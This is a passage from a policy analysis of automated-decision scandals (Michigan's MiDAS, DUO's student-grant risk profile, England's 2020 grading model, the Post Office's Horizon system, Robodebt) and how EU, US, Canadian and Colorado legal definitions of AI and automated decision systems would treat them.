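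The state then took money from people's wages and tax refunds without due process, according to a lawsuit the Michigan Attorney General (2022) described when settling it. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* explained that MiDAS looked back over six years of records, so people had to account for benefits they had received as early as 2007.

Between October 2013 and August 2015, MiDAS produced more than 50,000 potential fraud cases, and an initial state review found an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017). That rate applies only to fraud findings that no person had reviewed. The state auditor found that only 8% of appeals confirmed the fraud, an error rate of 92%, but people who appeal are more likely than others to be innocent. The most useful figure may be the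 later total of about 40,000 people wrongly accused, cited by University of Michigan (2024) researchers, which implies that most of the findings were wrong.

Claimants sued in 2015, and the automatic decisions ended that August, after 22 months. The auditor's 2016 reports helped establish how bad the system was. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), one report found that the agency had not given the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. A car workers' union and others settled their federal lawsuit in early 2017, and a lawyer in the case expected more than 35,000 people to have their fraud findings reversed.

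Compensation beyond refunds took much longer. The state fought the 2015 lawsuit up to the Michigan Supreme Court, which ruled in 2022 that the claimants could seek money for the violation of their rights. The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). Only people who had first lost money on or after 9 March 2015 were eligible, so many of those the agency had wrongly accused in the first year received nothing from the settlement.

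### DUO's risk profile

Dutch students who live away from their parents can receive a higher grant. From 2012, DUO, the agency that pays it, gave each student a risk score to find those who claimed the higher grant while still living at home. The score was based on the type of education, the distance between the student's address and the parents' address, and age. Students in vocational education scored higher than students at universities of applied sciences, who scored higher than students at research universities, according to a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

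The score alone did not cost anyone money, and people took part in each of the three later stages. Staff chose whom to investigate from the scored list, and an outside firm visited the address and sometimes questioned neighbours. The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) explained to parliament that DUO then assessed the firm's report and decided whether to reclaim the grant and whether to add a fine.

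Although the profile did not include ethnicity or nationality, students with a non-European migration background scored higher on its criteria, so DUO selected them more often for checks and home visits. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that the criteria had no objective justification and that the scoring was discriminatory and unlawful, according to the technology magazine Computable. The distance between addresses did correlate with misuse of the grant, but staff picked students who lived within two kilometres of their parents more often than the scores would predict, so the formula does not explain all of the imbalance. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* ("Reckless risk profiling", 2024) describes the whole procedure as discriminatory.

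The method ran for eleven years before two Dutch news organisations, NOS op 3 and Investico, reported on it in June 2023. The minister immediately stopped the use of the profile and commissioned an investigation from the accounting firm PwC. In March 2024 the government acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. In November it decided to reverse every financial penalty resulting from the checks between 2012 and June 2023, whether or not the student had cheated, saying that DUO had obtained the information behind the penalties unlawfully.

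DUO began the repayments in September 2025, more than two years after it dropped the profile. According to the magazine LINDA., the government set aside €61 million and over 10,000 students qualify. In April 2026 the minister wrote to parliament that the discrimination itself might also have caused students other financial and emotional damage.

### England's 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. For each subject, schools in England instead sent in the grade they judged each student would most likely have achieved, and a ranking of the students. Ofqual, the exam regulator, designed a statistical model to turn the rankings into grades. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calls this model the direct centre-level performance approach, a "centre" being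 a school or college.

The model worked out how many of each grade a school should get in a subject, then gave them out in order of rank. In simplified form, it calculated the share of students at each grade as

share in 2020 = past share + r × (expected share for the 2020 class − expected share for past classes)

The past share came from the school's recent results. The expected shares came from national data on how students with given earlier results usually perform later, and r was the proportion of students whose earlier results were on record. Suppose 20% of a school's past history students got an A. Based on earlier results, 22% of those students and 25% of this year's would be expected to get one. With r equal to 1, the school's share of As is 20 + (25 − 22) = 23%, or about seven students in a class of 30. The student ranked eighth gets a B at best, even if the teacher was sure they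 would get an A.

In classes of about five or fewer, the model used the teachers' grades, and in classes of up to about fifteen it combined them with its own calculation. Private schools have more small classes, so their students more often received their teachers' grades. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that the calculation lowered teachers' grades by similar amounts across socio-economic groups, though better-off students had larger reductions at the top grades and poorer students had larger reductions at the lower ones.

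Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August 2020, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than their teachers had submitted. This figure does not show how many grades were wrong, because nobody sat the exams and the teachers' grades were on average well above those of earlier years. The unfairness was clearer in individual cases. A strong student at a school with weak past results could not get a top grade if nobody at the school had done so before, unless the current class's earlier results suggested that someone would.

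Students protested, and the government and Ofqual abandoned the model four days later. Everyone received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020). But some universities had already filled their courses and asked students to wait a year.

### Horizon

Horizon, the accounting system of Britain's Post Office, records each sale and payment and calculates how much cash and stock a branch should hold. Most branches are small businesses run by self-employed postmasters. If a postmaster counted less than Horizon's figure, the Post Office could require the postmaster to pay the shortfall. If a fault entered a £1,000 cash delivery twice, for example, the branch would appear £1,000 short although no money was missing.

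The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that faults of this general kind, producing illusory losses and gains, affected both the original system and the version that replaced it in 2010. Before the Post Office began installing Horizon in 1999, some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, had discovered that it could produce these false losses and gains. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data was always accurate. Between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales based on Horizon figures, helped by a legal presumption that computers work properly.

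The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people were prosecuted but not convicted, and they still suffered bad publicity or financial loss. The Post Office suspended thousands more postmasters or ended their contracts. Many accused people pleaded guilty to false accounting, probably because their lawyers warned that a conviction for theft would mean prison. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon. The inquiry's chair could not determine whether Horizon caused these deaths but considers it a real possibility. At least 59 other people told him they had contemplated suicide.

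Postmasters complained almost as soon as Horizon arrived. They formed a campaign group in 2009, and 555 of them sued. In December 2019, twenty years after the roll-out, the High Court accepted their main contentions about the software. Parliament passed a law in 2024 that quashed hundreds of convictions, but it did not cover the roughly 100 prosecutions of postmasters brought by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Reviews of those prosecutions were still under way in late July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

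About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025, and the inquiry expected the number to rise. It found problems with the payment schemes and made nineteen recommendations, including free legal advice for claimants in the largest scheme and redress for close relatives. Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* (2026) reported that MPs were still urging ministers to clear the remaining shortfall claims by the end of the year. The Post Office still uses a version of Horizon. The inquiry's chair initially assumed that this version was much sturdier than its predecessors, but now doubts this after hearing from Fujitsu and current postmasters.

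### How the EU and US definitions would classify the five systems

None of these systems was subject to the EU Act or the US federal memoranda, because of when it ran or who ran it, but the table treats them all as if they were covered. In the table, "US" means section 238(g) read with OMB's notes.

| System | EU AI Act | US | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Outside | Outside | EU: rules "defined solely by natural persons"; US: "human-defined rules" |
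| MiDAS | Outside, unless a learned score flagged cases | Outside, unless a learned score flagged cases | The same |
| DUO's risk profile | Outside if staff chose the scores, otherwise arguable | Outside if staff chose the scores, otherwise inside | The same |
| 2020 grading model | Arguable | Inside | EU: "infers"; US: no system is "too simple" |
| Horizon | Outside | Outside | EU: "infers"; US: "human-defined rules" |

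Robodebt is the clearest illustration of how far the legal meaning of "infers" is from the ordinary one. In the ordinary sense, the software inferred what people had earned in a fortnight, and even the National Anti-Corruption Commission writes of recipients having to rebut an "inference". But officials had decided in advance how to calculate the fortnightly figure from the yearly total, and the software only divided and subtracted. A system still has to have learned from data, even if an average counts as a small statistical model and OMB's notes do not exempt a system for being simple. Robodebt's flaw was that it had learned nothing about how earnings vary.

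Whether MiDAS counts as an AI system depends on how it chose which claims to flag, and little about that is public. The matching of records, the deadlines and the automatic penalties were all fixed rules. One of the contractors, SAS, sells statistical software for detecting fraud. If a model trained on past cases chose which claims to flag, that part would probably be an AI system in both jurisdictions, though the rules that turned a flag into a penalty would still be ordinary software.

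DUO's profile resembles the points totals of the two imagined agencies, so whether it counts as AI depends on whether staff chose the scores from experience or calculated them from earlier investigations. Even if they calculated the scores, the European Commission might consider the profile too basic to qualify. A definition based on technique is hard to apply here because, for most of the agency's history, only a few employees knew how the profile had come about and what justified it.

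The grading model is the only one of the five that certainly took its numbers from data. It may or may not meet the Act's definition. It used national results to predict how a class would perform, which fits the idea of deriving a model from data. But people fixed the formula, its main input was a school's past distribution of grades, and the Commission excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule can match. Under the OMB notes, the model's simplicity does not matter, and its behaviour did not come only from human-defined rules because past results determined its outputs.

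Horizon has the weakest claim to be AI, since it only kept accounts. Nobody intended the faults that ruined people, so "human-defined" is a slightly odd description of them. But the faults were errors in ordinary code, not behaviour the system had learned, so they do not make Horizon AI.

The Act's high-risk rules would have been relevant to at least four of the systems if the EU definition had covered them. Annex III lists software that authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential public benefits, and software that evaluates learning outcomes. These categories cover Robodebt, MiDAS and the grading model fairly directly, and DUO's profile too if a student grant is an essential benefit. Horizon would probably have needed a change to the list as well as the definition, because Annex III does not mention bookkeeping.

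Whether a system counts as AI bears no relation to how long its harm lasted. The grading model, the only one of these systems that could reasonably be called AI, ran for four days after it issued its first results. Robodebt lasted more than four years, DUO's profile lasted eleven, and the Post Office prosecuted people using Horizon data for thirteen. One likely reason is that the grading model's harm was easier to see. Hundreds of thousands of students got their results on the same morning and could ask their teachers what grades the teachers had submitted. People harmed by the other systems mostly faced an accusation alone, and each had to show that an official record was wrong.

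### What the five cases cannot show

These cases were selected because they became scandals, so they can't be used to estimate how often rule-based software does harm. Governments run a very large number of programs that apply fixed rules, and most never lead to an inquiry. Five failures also don't show that simple software is more dangerous than machine learning or than clerks working on paper. Calculating a rate of harm would require a list of all the systems in use, including harmless ones, and an independent check of a random sample of their decisions.

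The figures for each case also have limits. The 93% for MiDAS refers to accusations, Robodebt's 433,000 includes only people with debts from averaging, not everyone the programme contacted, and Horizon's 10,000 claimants are the people who were eligible for compensation by 2025. Selection may also cause the record to understate harm. Robodebt, Horizon and MiDAS became scandals partly because victims could organise lawsuits. A faulty formula that takes a small amount from each of many people might leave no record at all if they never learn of one another's losses.

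Horizon and Robodebt show that software can harm very large numbers of people without learning anything from data, and can keep doing so for years after its users have reason to know it is wrong. Either case is enough to refute the idea that systems outside the definition are harmless.

### Whether incident databases would record them

Researchers often use incident databases to estimate how frequently AI causes harm. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. Applied strictly, with the OECD's own definition of an AI system, this definition would exclude Horizon, Robodebt and, judging by what is public about how it worked, MiDAS. The grading model might qualify, and whether DUO's profile would qualify depends on where its scores came from.

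Editors do not always apply their definitions so strictly. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI, contains reports on MiDAS. One of them describes a computer system that "operated without human supervision", a phrase that describes the role of people and does not indicate whether the software learned or inferred. Including MiDAS makes sense if the purpose is to learn from failures of automation, but it means that the database's contents do not match the definition of AI in any of the statutes.

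Counts from AI incident databases are hard to use in an argument about legal definitions, because they depend on which systems the editors include. If the editors leave out rule-based systems, a search will miss the harms those systems caused. If they include whatever the press calls an algorithm, the total for "AI" will contain harms that an AI statute would not cover. A researcher could still use a database to find individual cases, then check in court records or audits how each system worked.

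## The case for leaving simple software out

An AI law that covered Robodebt would also have to cover a lot of harmless software, because any spreadsheet can do Robodebt's calculation, which divided a yearly total by 26. The governments, insurers, banks and lawyers who wanted a narrow definition in the EU Act argued that people can predict and inspect ordinary programs, that the new risks come from learning and opacity, and that a wide definition would put duties on spreadsheets and on formulas that actuaries have used for decades. They also wanted firms to know in advance which software the law covers. They got much of what they asked for between 2021 and 2024.

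### From a list of techniques to the word "infers"

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 covered software built with any technique on a list. The list, headed *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*, was Annex I of the proposal and had three entries:

- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems and inference engines
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (revising a probability as evidence arrives), and search and optimisation methods

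The third entry covered a lot of ordinary software. Suppose a bakery uses a spreadsheet to forecast Saturday's bread sales by averaging sales from the last four Saturdays. That is a statistical approach to a human-defined objective, so the spreadsheet would have counted as an AI system.

Lawyers objected early. *AI or More?* (2021), a post on Oxford Law Blogs, criticised the draft for regulating an "unspecified object". *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, called the first definition a helpful starting point but warned that it was so broad it could cover many straightforward systems.

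The Commission soon began to read its text more narrowly, according to *European Council and Commission in agreement to narrow the scope* by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems. In the summer of 2021, Commission staff told operators of public-sector software that a system was AI only if people did not influence its rules, and that expert systems did not count, although the annex listed them. AlgorithmWatch then asked about an Austrian program that scored unemployed people's chances of finding work from a dozen weighted variables. A Commission spokesperson gave no final opinion but thought it would count as AI, because a regression on past data had produced the weights. On the same reading, the software that calculates French welfare payments was not AI, since it applies rules that people wrote.

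Member states wanted to go further. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) is a table of written comments from 17 governments. Portugal complained that the annex covered practically all computational techniques. It also found the definition circular, because the annex was supposed to specify which logical or statistical methods were AI methods but only listed logic and statistics. Slovakia asked for a real example of an AI system built only with techniques from the annex's third entry, and doubted that one existed. Poland proposed deleting statistical techniques. Denmark, in a paper that the Council of the EU (2021) circulated two weeks earlier, asked for a recital excluding "codified rules" and doubted that the Commission should be able to change something so fundamental by delegated act.

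In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations, proposed covering only systems that learn. The position the Council adopted on 6 December 2022 was wider. As Pingen (2023) reports in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, it covered machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches, so it dropped only the third entry of the annex. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, commended the Council's handling of the definition but still feared that the Act would limit the use of AI in Europe.

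| Text | Machine learning | Logic and expert systems | Statistics, search and optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Slovenian compromise, November 2021 | Covered | Left out | Left out |
| Council position, December 2022 | Covered | Covered | Left out |
| Final Act, 2024 | Covered | Covered if the system infers | Depends on what "infers" means |

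The final Act has no list of techniques, but recital 12 keeps the Council's two categories, naming machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that enable a system to infer. Denmark had asked for a recital on codified rules, and the passage on rules "defined solely by natural persons" covers the substance of that request.

### Who reads the readable software

The central claim of the narrow view is that a person can look at ordinary software and see what it will do. The German Association of Actuaries, in *DAV Calls for Legal Clarification* (2026), illustrates this with a generalised linear model, a type of formula that adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a prediction. Its made-up example predicts how many claims a driver will make in a year:

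log(claims) = −3.50 − 0.025 × age + 0.000045 × mileage + 0.18 × regional class + 0.14 × vehicle class

For a 40-year-old with an annual mileage of 12,000, in regional class 3, with a car in vehicle class 2, the right-hand side is −3.14, so the prediction is e^−3.14, or about 0.043 claims a year. For a 20-year-old with the same car, address and mileage, the sum is −2.64 and the prediction is 0.071. Being 20 years younger raises the prediction by 65%, and you can see from the formula that this holds for every car and region. The actuaries fitted a neural network to the same data for comparison. Its predictions rose and fell irregularly with age in places, and no single number gave the effect of age.

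The actuaries are right about the formula, but a readable formula protects people only if someone reads it and can act on what they find, as usually happens in finance. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Key Considerations for the Implementation of the AI Act* (2026) describes independent reviews of each model's design and data, regular tests of predictions against results, and records of every change. Banks and insurers do this largely because supervisors require it.

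Public agencies and the Post Office often had no routine for checking their software. In the three cases with the worst harm, the software was simple enough to check, but things went wrong in different ways. At DUO, hardly anyone knew where the risk profile had come from. Australia's Ombudsman examined Robodebt and cleared it after an official misled him. Fujitsu employees found Horizon's faults before the roll-out, but the Post Office kept insisting that the figures were accurate.

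The Austrian employment score is better evidence for the narrow view. AlgorithmWatch reported in 2019 that the score discriminated against women, which is probably easier to show with a dozen weights than with a neural network. But the report came from an outside organisation, which also pointed out that the Act would have placed no requirements on the program under the Slovenian compromise.

Some rule-based software is also hard to read because there is so much of it. The French welfare program consists of millions of lines of COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, that the agency accumulated over the years. A programmer could follow any one line, but AlgorithmWatch found that the program could automatically create debts that recipients did not owe.

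### Learning and opacity as the source of risk

The Czech government made the second argument in its 2021 comments, saying that systems that run on unchanging rules, and statistical methods such as regression, "do not pose similar risk" to that of complex autonomous systems that learn. EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, likewise asked lawmakers in its *Letter to co-legislators on the AI Act* (2022) to define AI by features that distinguish it from traditional mathematical models, such as the capacity to learn from data.

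There are good reasons to treat learned software differently. Nobody wrote down the rule it applies, so nobody can check the rule before use, and the software's errors may turn up in cases the developers never tried. Many of the Act's high-risk duties address these problems. A requirement to examine training data for bias cannot apply to a program without training data, so Article 10 limits its data rules to test data when a system involves no training.

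The argument for leaving simple software out is weaker when it relies on adaptiveness. In the Commission's consultation on the definition, the *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation for Commission Guidelines* (2024), the Actuarial Association of Europe wanted pricing formulas, mortality tables and similar tools left out because their parameters stay fixed after calibration and people have to update them by hand. But that reason would also exempt most commercial machine learning models, which developers also freeze before release. The Commission had already told respondents in its questionnaire that autonomy and adaptiveness "are not decisive" for separating AI from other software.

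Opacity is the remaining ground for separating AI from simple software. Poland tried to build it into the definition, with a test of whether a system shows "some degree of autonomy or unexplainability of processing". The test is attractive because developers could avoid the law by making their software easier to explain. But software can also be unexplainable in practice because the code is enormous or the people who understood it have left. A court applying the Polish wording might have had to classify the French welfare program as AI, even though Poland intended to exclude hand-written rules.

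The Czech comment offered no evidence that simple systems carry less risk, and the five recorded cases cannot provide a rate of harm to compare. The cases do show that how a system is used matters a great deal. The bakery's average and Robodebt's average are technically almost the same, but the bakery uses its average to decide how much bread to bake, while the government used Robodebt's to decide who owed it money.

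### Which duties would reach a spreadsheet

The bakery's spreadsheet would have been an AI system under the 2021 proposal, but it would not have faced the duties for high-risk systems, because forecasting bread sales is not on the list of high-risk uses. The same is true of the German actuaries' example, because car insurance is not on the list either.

In 2021, the Netherlands worried that a broad definition, a long list of techniques and broadly worded high-risk areas could together cover systems with minimal risk to fundamental rights. For example, a school might rank applicants in a spreadsheet by their average marks. Admission to education is a listed high-risk use, so under the 2021 wording the spreadsheet would have needed the full set of high-risk controls.

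*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes the Commission's estimate that the draft Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, which the Commission called a theoretical maximum. A study the Commission had ordered put the figure at up to 17%. For a model that costs €200,000 to develop, these estimates range from €12,000 to €34,000. The percentages are unlikely to hold for very small programs. The school's spreadsheet may have taken an afternoon to make, and writing a risk management plan and technical documentation for it would take more than 17% of that time. The complaint about burden is therefore strong for cheap software in a listed use, and schools, small employers and local offices are most likely to feel that burden.

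Banks and insurers complain more about duplication. The German actuaries argue that covering their classical methods would add a second set of rules on top of Solvency II, the EU's rulebook for insurers, and national supervision, with no visible gain for consumers. Some controls, such as validation and documentation, do overlap. But Solvency II is mainly meant to ensure that insurers can pay claims, so an insurer's models could be excellent by that standard and still price a particular group of applicants unfairly.

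Lawmakers could address the insurers' complaint without changing the definition. According to the German actuaries, EIOPA's chairperson has suggested exempting generalised linear models and similar methods from the high-risk rules. These methods could still count as AI systems, and a social scoring scheme that used one would still be illegal. The German Insurance Association wants the definition to exclude them, which would also exempt them from the bans.

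It is unclear how much ordinary software a wide definition would cover. The Portuguese, Slovak, Czech, Polish and Danish comments on the definition did not estimate how many programs the 2021 wording would have covered. The two German industry papers of 2026 do not estimate how many a wider reading of the final text would add, although the banking committee wrote on behalf of about 2,500 companies and warned of "broad-based effects". A count would require an inventory of ordinary software in listed uses, and firms have had no reason to keep one. Without it, the per-system cost estimates cannot be turned into a total, and neither side can say whether the 2021 wording would have burdened thousands of harmless programs or millions.

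### Certainty for firms

Insurers asked from the start for a "very clear and precise" definition (Insurance Europe, *Insurers call on EC to narrow its definition of AI*, 2021). The request is reasonable, because a company has to decide whether to budget for compliance before it builds a system. It isn't obvious that narrowing the definition made it clearer or more precise.

*Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), by the think tank CEPS, examined some 380 responses to the consultation of late 2024. Respondents rated how much each part of the final definition needed clarifying, from 1 to 10. For "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", 142 chose 10, while for "a machine-based system", 125 chose 1. Respondents most wanted clarification of the inference wording, which had replaced the annex. The annex's list was too long, but a firm could check whether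 its software used a listed method, such as statistics.

The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 helped for a while, and EIOPA thought their exclusions might make the Act's effect on insurers more targeted than expected. But the guidelines are not binding, so the exclusions can be widened or narrowed. By April 2026, after firms had spent a year planning around the exclusions, the German Banking Industry Committee was worried that the EU's AI Office might interpret the Act's definition of AI to include common statistical methods. Two months later, the German actuaries said a "grey area" remained around regression, which the bankers had understood to be explicitly excluded.

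The bankers propose classifying a system as AI if adaptive, data-driven or not fully traceable mechanisms materially influence its "decision-shaping logic". A regression that a bank uses alone would be ordinary software, but the same regression at the end of a system that keeps choosing new variables would be part of an AI system. This distinction is sensible but would not be easy to apply, because supervisors would have to judge each system as a whole and could easily disagree.

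Many respondents to the consultation also wanted rule-based systems, regression and spreadsheet macros left out. This level of support is less telling than it looks, because providers, deployers and industry organisations made up 47% of respondents, and citizens under 6%. But CAIDP Europe, a civil-society group, also asked for a clear line between simple software and AI systems that affect safety or rights. CEPS itself recommended a complexity threshold that would count only models with significant complexity and learning capability as AI, and said regulators should look at a system's effects on society as well as its technical features.

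### The incentive to use cruder software

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, argued against a complexity threshold in *Wired* in March 2022. The Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition* quotes and summarises her essay. She objected to limiting AI to "complex" machine learning, or to reasoning that people ordinarily understand as intelligent, because this could leave systems without oversight. She also warned that a bad definition might push companies and governments "to use the second-best system. Or third." The summary applies this warning to overly broad definitions, but it applies at least as well to narrow ones. If legal duties cover only sophisticated software, the easiest way to avoid them is to use something cruder. Bryson preferred a simple, broad definition, which she thought would encourage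 clear and maintainable systems.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights organisation Access Now criticised narrow definitions of AI, AlgorithmWatch reported in 2021. He argued that if the law equated AI with machine learning, companies might avoid machine learning and choose expert systems, which would defeat the EU's stated aim of promoting AI.

The German actuaries predict the opposite of a broad definition. They argue that if transparent formulas carry the same duties as neural networks, firms lose a reason to prefer the formulas and may move to models that are harder to understand. This effect is probably small, since a transparent formula would still be easier to document and explain, and so cheaper to make compliant with the Act.

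These arguments are less opposed than they look. Both sides expect firms to use more simple software if it is exempt. The actuaries welcome this because they are thinking of a well-tested formula that a supervisor can read. Bryson's and Leufer's objection applies when the simple program is worse than the one it replaces, such as a crude points table that rejects good job applicants a trained model would have kept.

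The cost estimates give a rough idea of the size of the incentive. Suppose the better model costs €200,000 to develop and complying with the duties costs another €34,000. A firm would switch to the exempt program only if the better model's advantage were worth less than €34,000 to it. A large bank whose model prevents millions in bad loans would not switch, but an employer choosing between two similar tools for sorting CVs might. Legal risk and delay could add to the incentive. Nobody can observe the effect yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027.

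In *From Definition to Regulation* (2025), a chapter published after the Act was adopted, Bryson calls the law "rock-solid", so she evidently does not think the narrowing ruined it.

A firm might also keep its software and change only the description. Several respondents to the consultation feared that developers would present AI systems as traditional software, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) similarly warns that providers could manipulate the measurable features of a system to avoid a high-risk classification. For example, a company could train a model on past applicants, note the cut-offs it learned, and have a programmer write them into an ordinary program as fixed rules. The new program would reject the same people as the model. Recital 12 excludes only systems based on rules defined solely by people, so the company should not escape the Act this way,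 but an inspector who saw only the finished code could not tell where the cut-offs came from.

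## The case for regulating automated decisions whatever the technique

The main attraction of laws on automated decision systems is that they apply whatever the technique. If a law covered the rejection of job applicants, the employer would have the same duties whether a programmer had written the hiring program's cut-offs or a model had learned them, and the inspector would not need to know which. Canada's federal government adopted such a rule for itself in 2019, and a bill in the United States Congress would do something similar for large companies. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law on high-risk AI with one on automated decisions.

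### Richardson's two definitions

A formula in an Excel spreadsheet cut the Medicaid benefits of 3,600 people in Idaho with developmental and intellectual disabilities by 20 or 30%. Medicaid is public health insurance, mainly for people on low incomes. Some of them became sicker as a result, and a court found the cuts unconstitutional. *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (Richardson, 2022) gives the case as an example of a system that people overlook because it does not resemble the technology in the news.

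Richardson objects to definitions that list techniques, such as the one in a New York City law on hiring software, which mentions linear regression, neural networks and decision trees. She argues that the judges, officials and members of the public who have to apply the law may not know what the terms mean, and that the list covers only the techniques of its day. She would describe software by what it does, in ordinary words such as "classifying" and "recommending". Most people can see the problem if a program only lists cases it should rank, but few can tell whether a regression suits a particular task.

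Richardson and a group of scholars and practitioners developed two definitions for government software. The comprehensive definition covers any tool, model or formula that uses computation to automate or aid government decisions. Richardson intends it for laws that gather information, such as those that set up a task force or order agencies to list their systems. The narrow definition is for laws that ban software or impose demanding duties such as audits. It covers only software that aids or replaces government decisions affecting people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety.

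With two definitions, a wider one for inventories and a narrower one for audits, New York City's task force might have avoided much of its dispute over spreadsheet formulas. A harmless formula would take up one line in an agency's inventory, but auditing it could take weeks.

Richardson would exempt spam filters because, although they classify messages by computation, agencies do not use them to make decisions about the public. She would judge accounting software case by case, because some agencies use it to plan layoffs or cut services. Horizon supports her caution, since the Post Office prosecuted people based on that accounting system's figures. She also warns that blanket exemptions encourage developers to design products to qualify for them. But if an agency has to study each program's history and use, it can't easily know in advance which programs the law covers. Insurers and banks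 wanted the EU definition to provide that certainty.

### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, not companies. It defines an automated decision system as "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" and mentions techniques from rules-based systems and regression to neural nets. Richardson counts this among the definitions that rely on technical terms, but the techniques are only examples, so the definition also covers software that uses other methods. The directive took effect in April 2019 and departments had a year to comply, according to AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an unofficial copy of the 2023 text.

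Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, whether the directive covers a program depends mostly on the word "judgment". The directive applies if software replaces or supports reasoning that an official would otherwise do, even when an officer makes the final decision. It covers software that estimates the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, filters job applicants or matches data from several sources for an officer. It does not cover software that automates calculations or applies "straightforward criteria" from legislation, such as a minimum age of 18.

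This test should cover a Canadian version of Robodebt. Australian law set how a fortnight's income reduced a fortnight's benefit, and a program that only applied that rule would be outside the directive. But the averaging was an assumption that officials had chosen, and it replaced an officer's judgment about whether someone had under-reported income. However, the department has to recognise this itself. Australian officials left the averaging out of their proposal to a cabinet committee, and officials like them could easily describe the program as a calculation.

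Excluding calculations also assumes that the software calculates correctly. A program that misapplies a statutory income limit because of a coding mistake still only implements a plain criterion, so the directive does not require anyone to assess it before it turns families away.

Departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that sorts each system into one of four levels, and publish the results before using the system. In the 2023 text, level I covers decisions with little or no impact, which need no outside review or advance notice. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. A level IV system, whose effects may be irreversible, also needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. In June 2025 the government amended the directive to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the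 Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt because of its governing statute. National security systems are also exempt, though the government encourages compliance where possible. The directive exempts any system that a department developed or bought before April 2020, unless the department has significantly modified it. Robodebt, MiDAS, DUO's profile and Horizon all started before that date. Rule-based programs can run for decades, so exempting old systems probably excludes many of the programs that a definition covering every technique was meant to include.

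### The Algorithmic Accountability bills

Senator Ron Wyden introduced the *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), the latest Senate version of the bill, in June 2025. It defines an automated decision system as any software or process that computes a result which "serves as a basis for a decision or judgment". The definition gives machine learning and statistics as examples and excludes "passive computing infrastructure", meaning intermediary technology that does not influence the outcome. The bill's duties depend on a "critical decision", one with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on someone's life. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a US campaign group that supports the bill, lists education, employment, utilities, finances, health care, housing and legal services among the areas it covers.

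Companies would have to assess the impact of their systems before and after deploying them. They would test whether performance differs by race, sex, age and other characteristics, try to reduce likely harm, and report each year to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They would also have to evaluate the process that the software replaced, including its known harms. Few other proposals require this comparison, which would help show whether a program treats people better or worse than the old process did.

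The Senate bill targets companies, so it probably would not cover a state agency's benefits program. Representative Yvette Clarke's House bill has the same title but may be narrower. PolicySoup's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), a summary of the House text, describes the bill's subject as "covered algorithms", meaning machine learning, AI and similar systems. If that is right, a bank that applied a hand-written points table to loan applications would have duties under the Senate bill but perhaps not under the House bill. The U.S. Congress' *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), a separate bill, similarly extends beyond AI only to techniques of "similar or greater complexity". So not all supporters of decision-based rules want to cover every technique.

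Both Algorithmic Accountability bills look unlikely to pass. Legislators first introduced the act in 2019. The latest Senate version has been in committee since June 2025, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), and the House version since September 2025.

### Colorado's move from AI to automated decisions

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, covered "high-risk" AI systems and defined AI much as the OECD does, by its capacity to infer. It would have required developers to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared companies would avoid doing business in the state. The act never took effect. After two years of delays and failed amendments, legislators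 introduced a replacement on 1 May 2026 and passed it on 9 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

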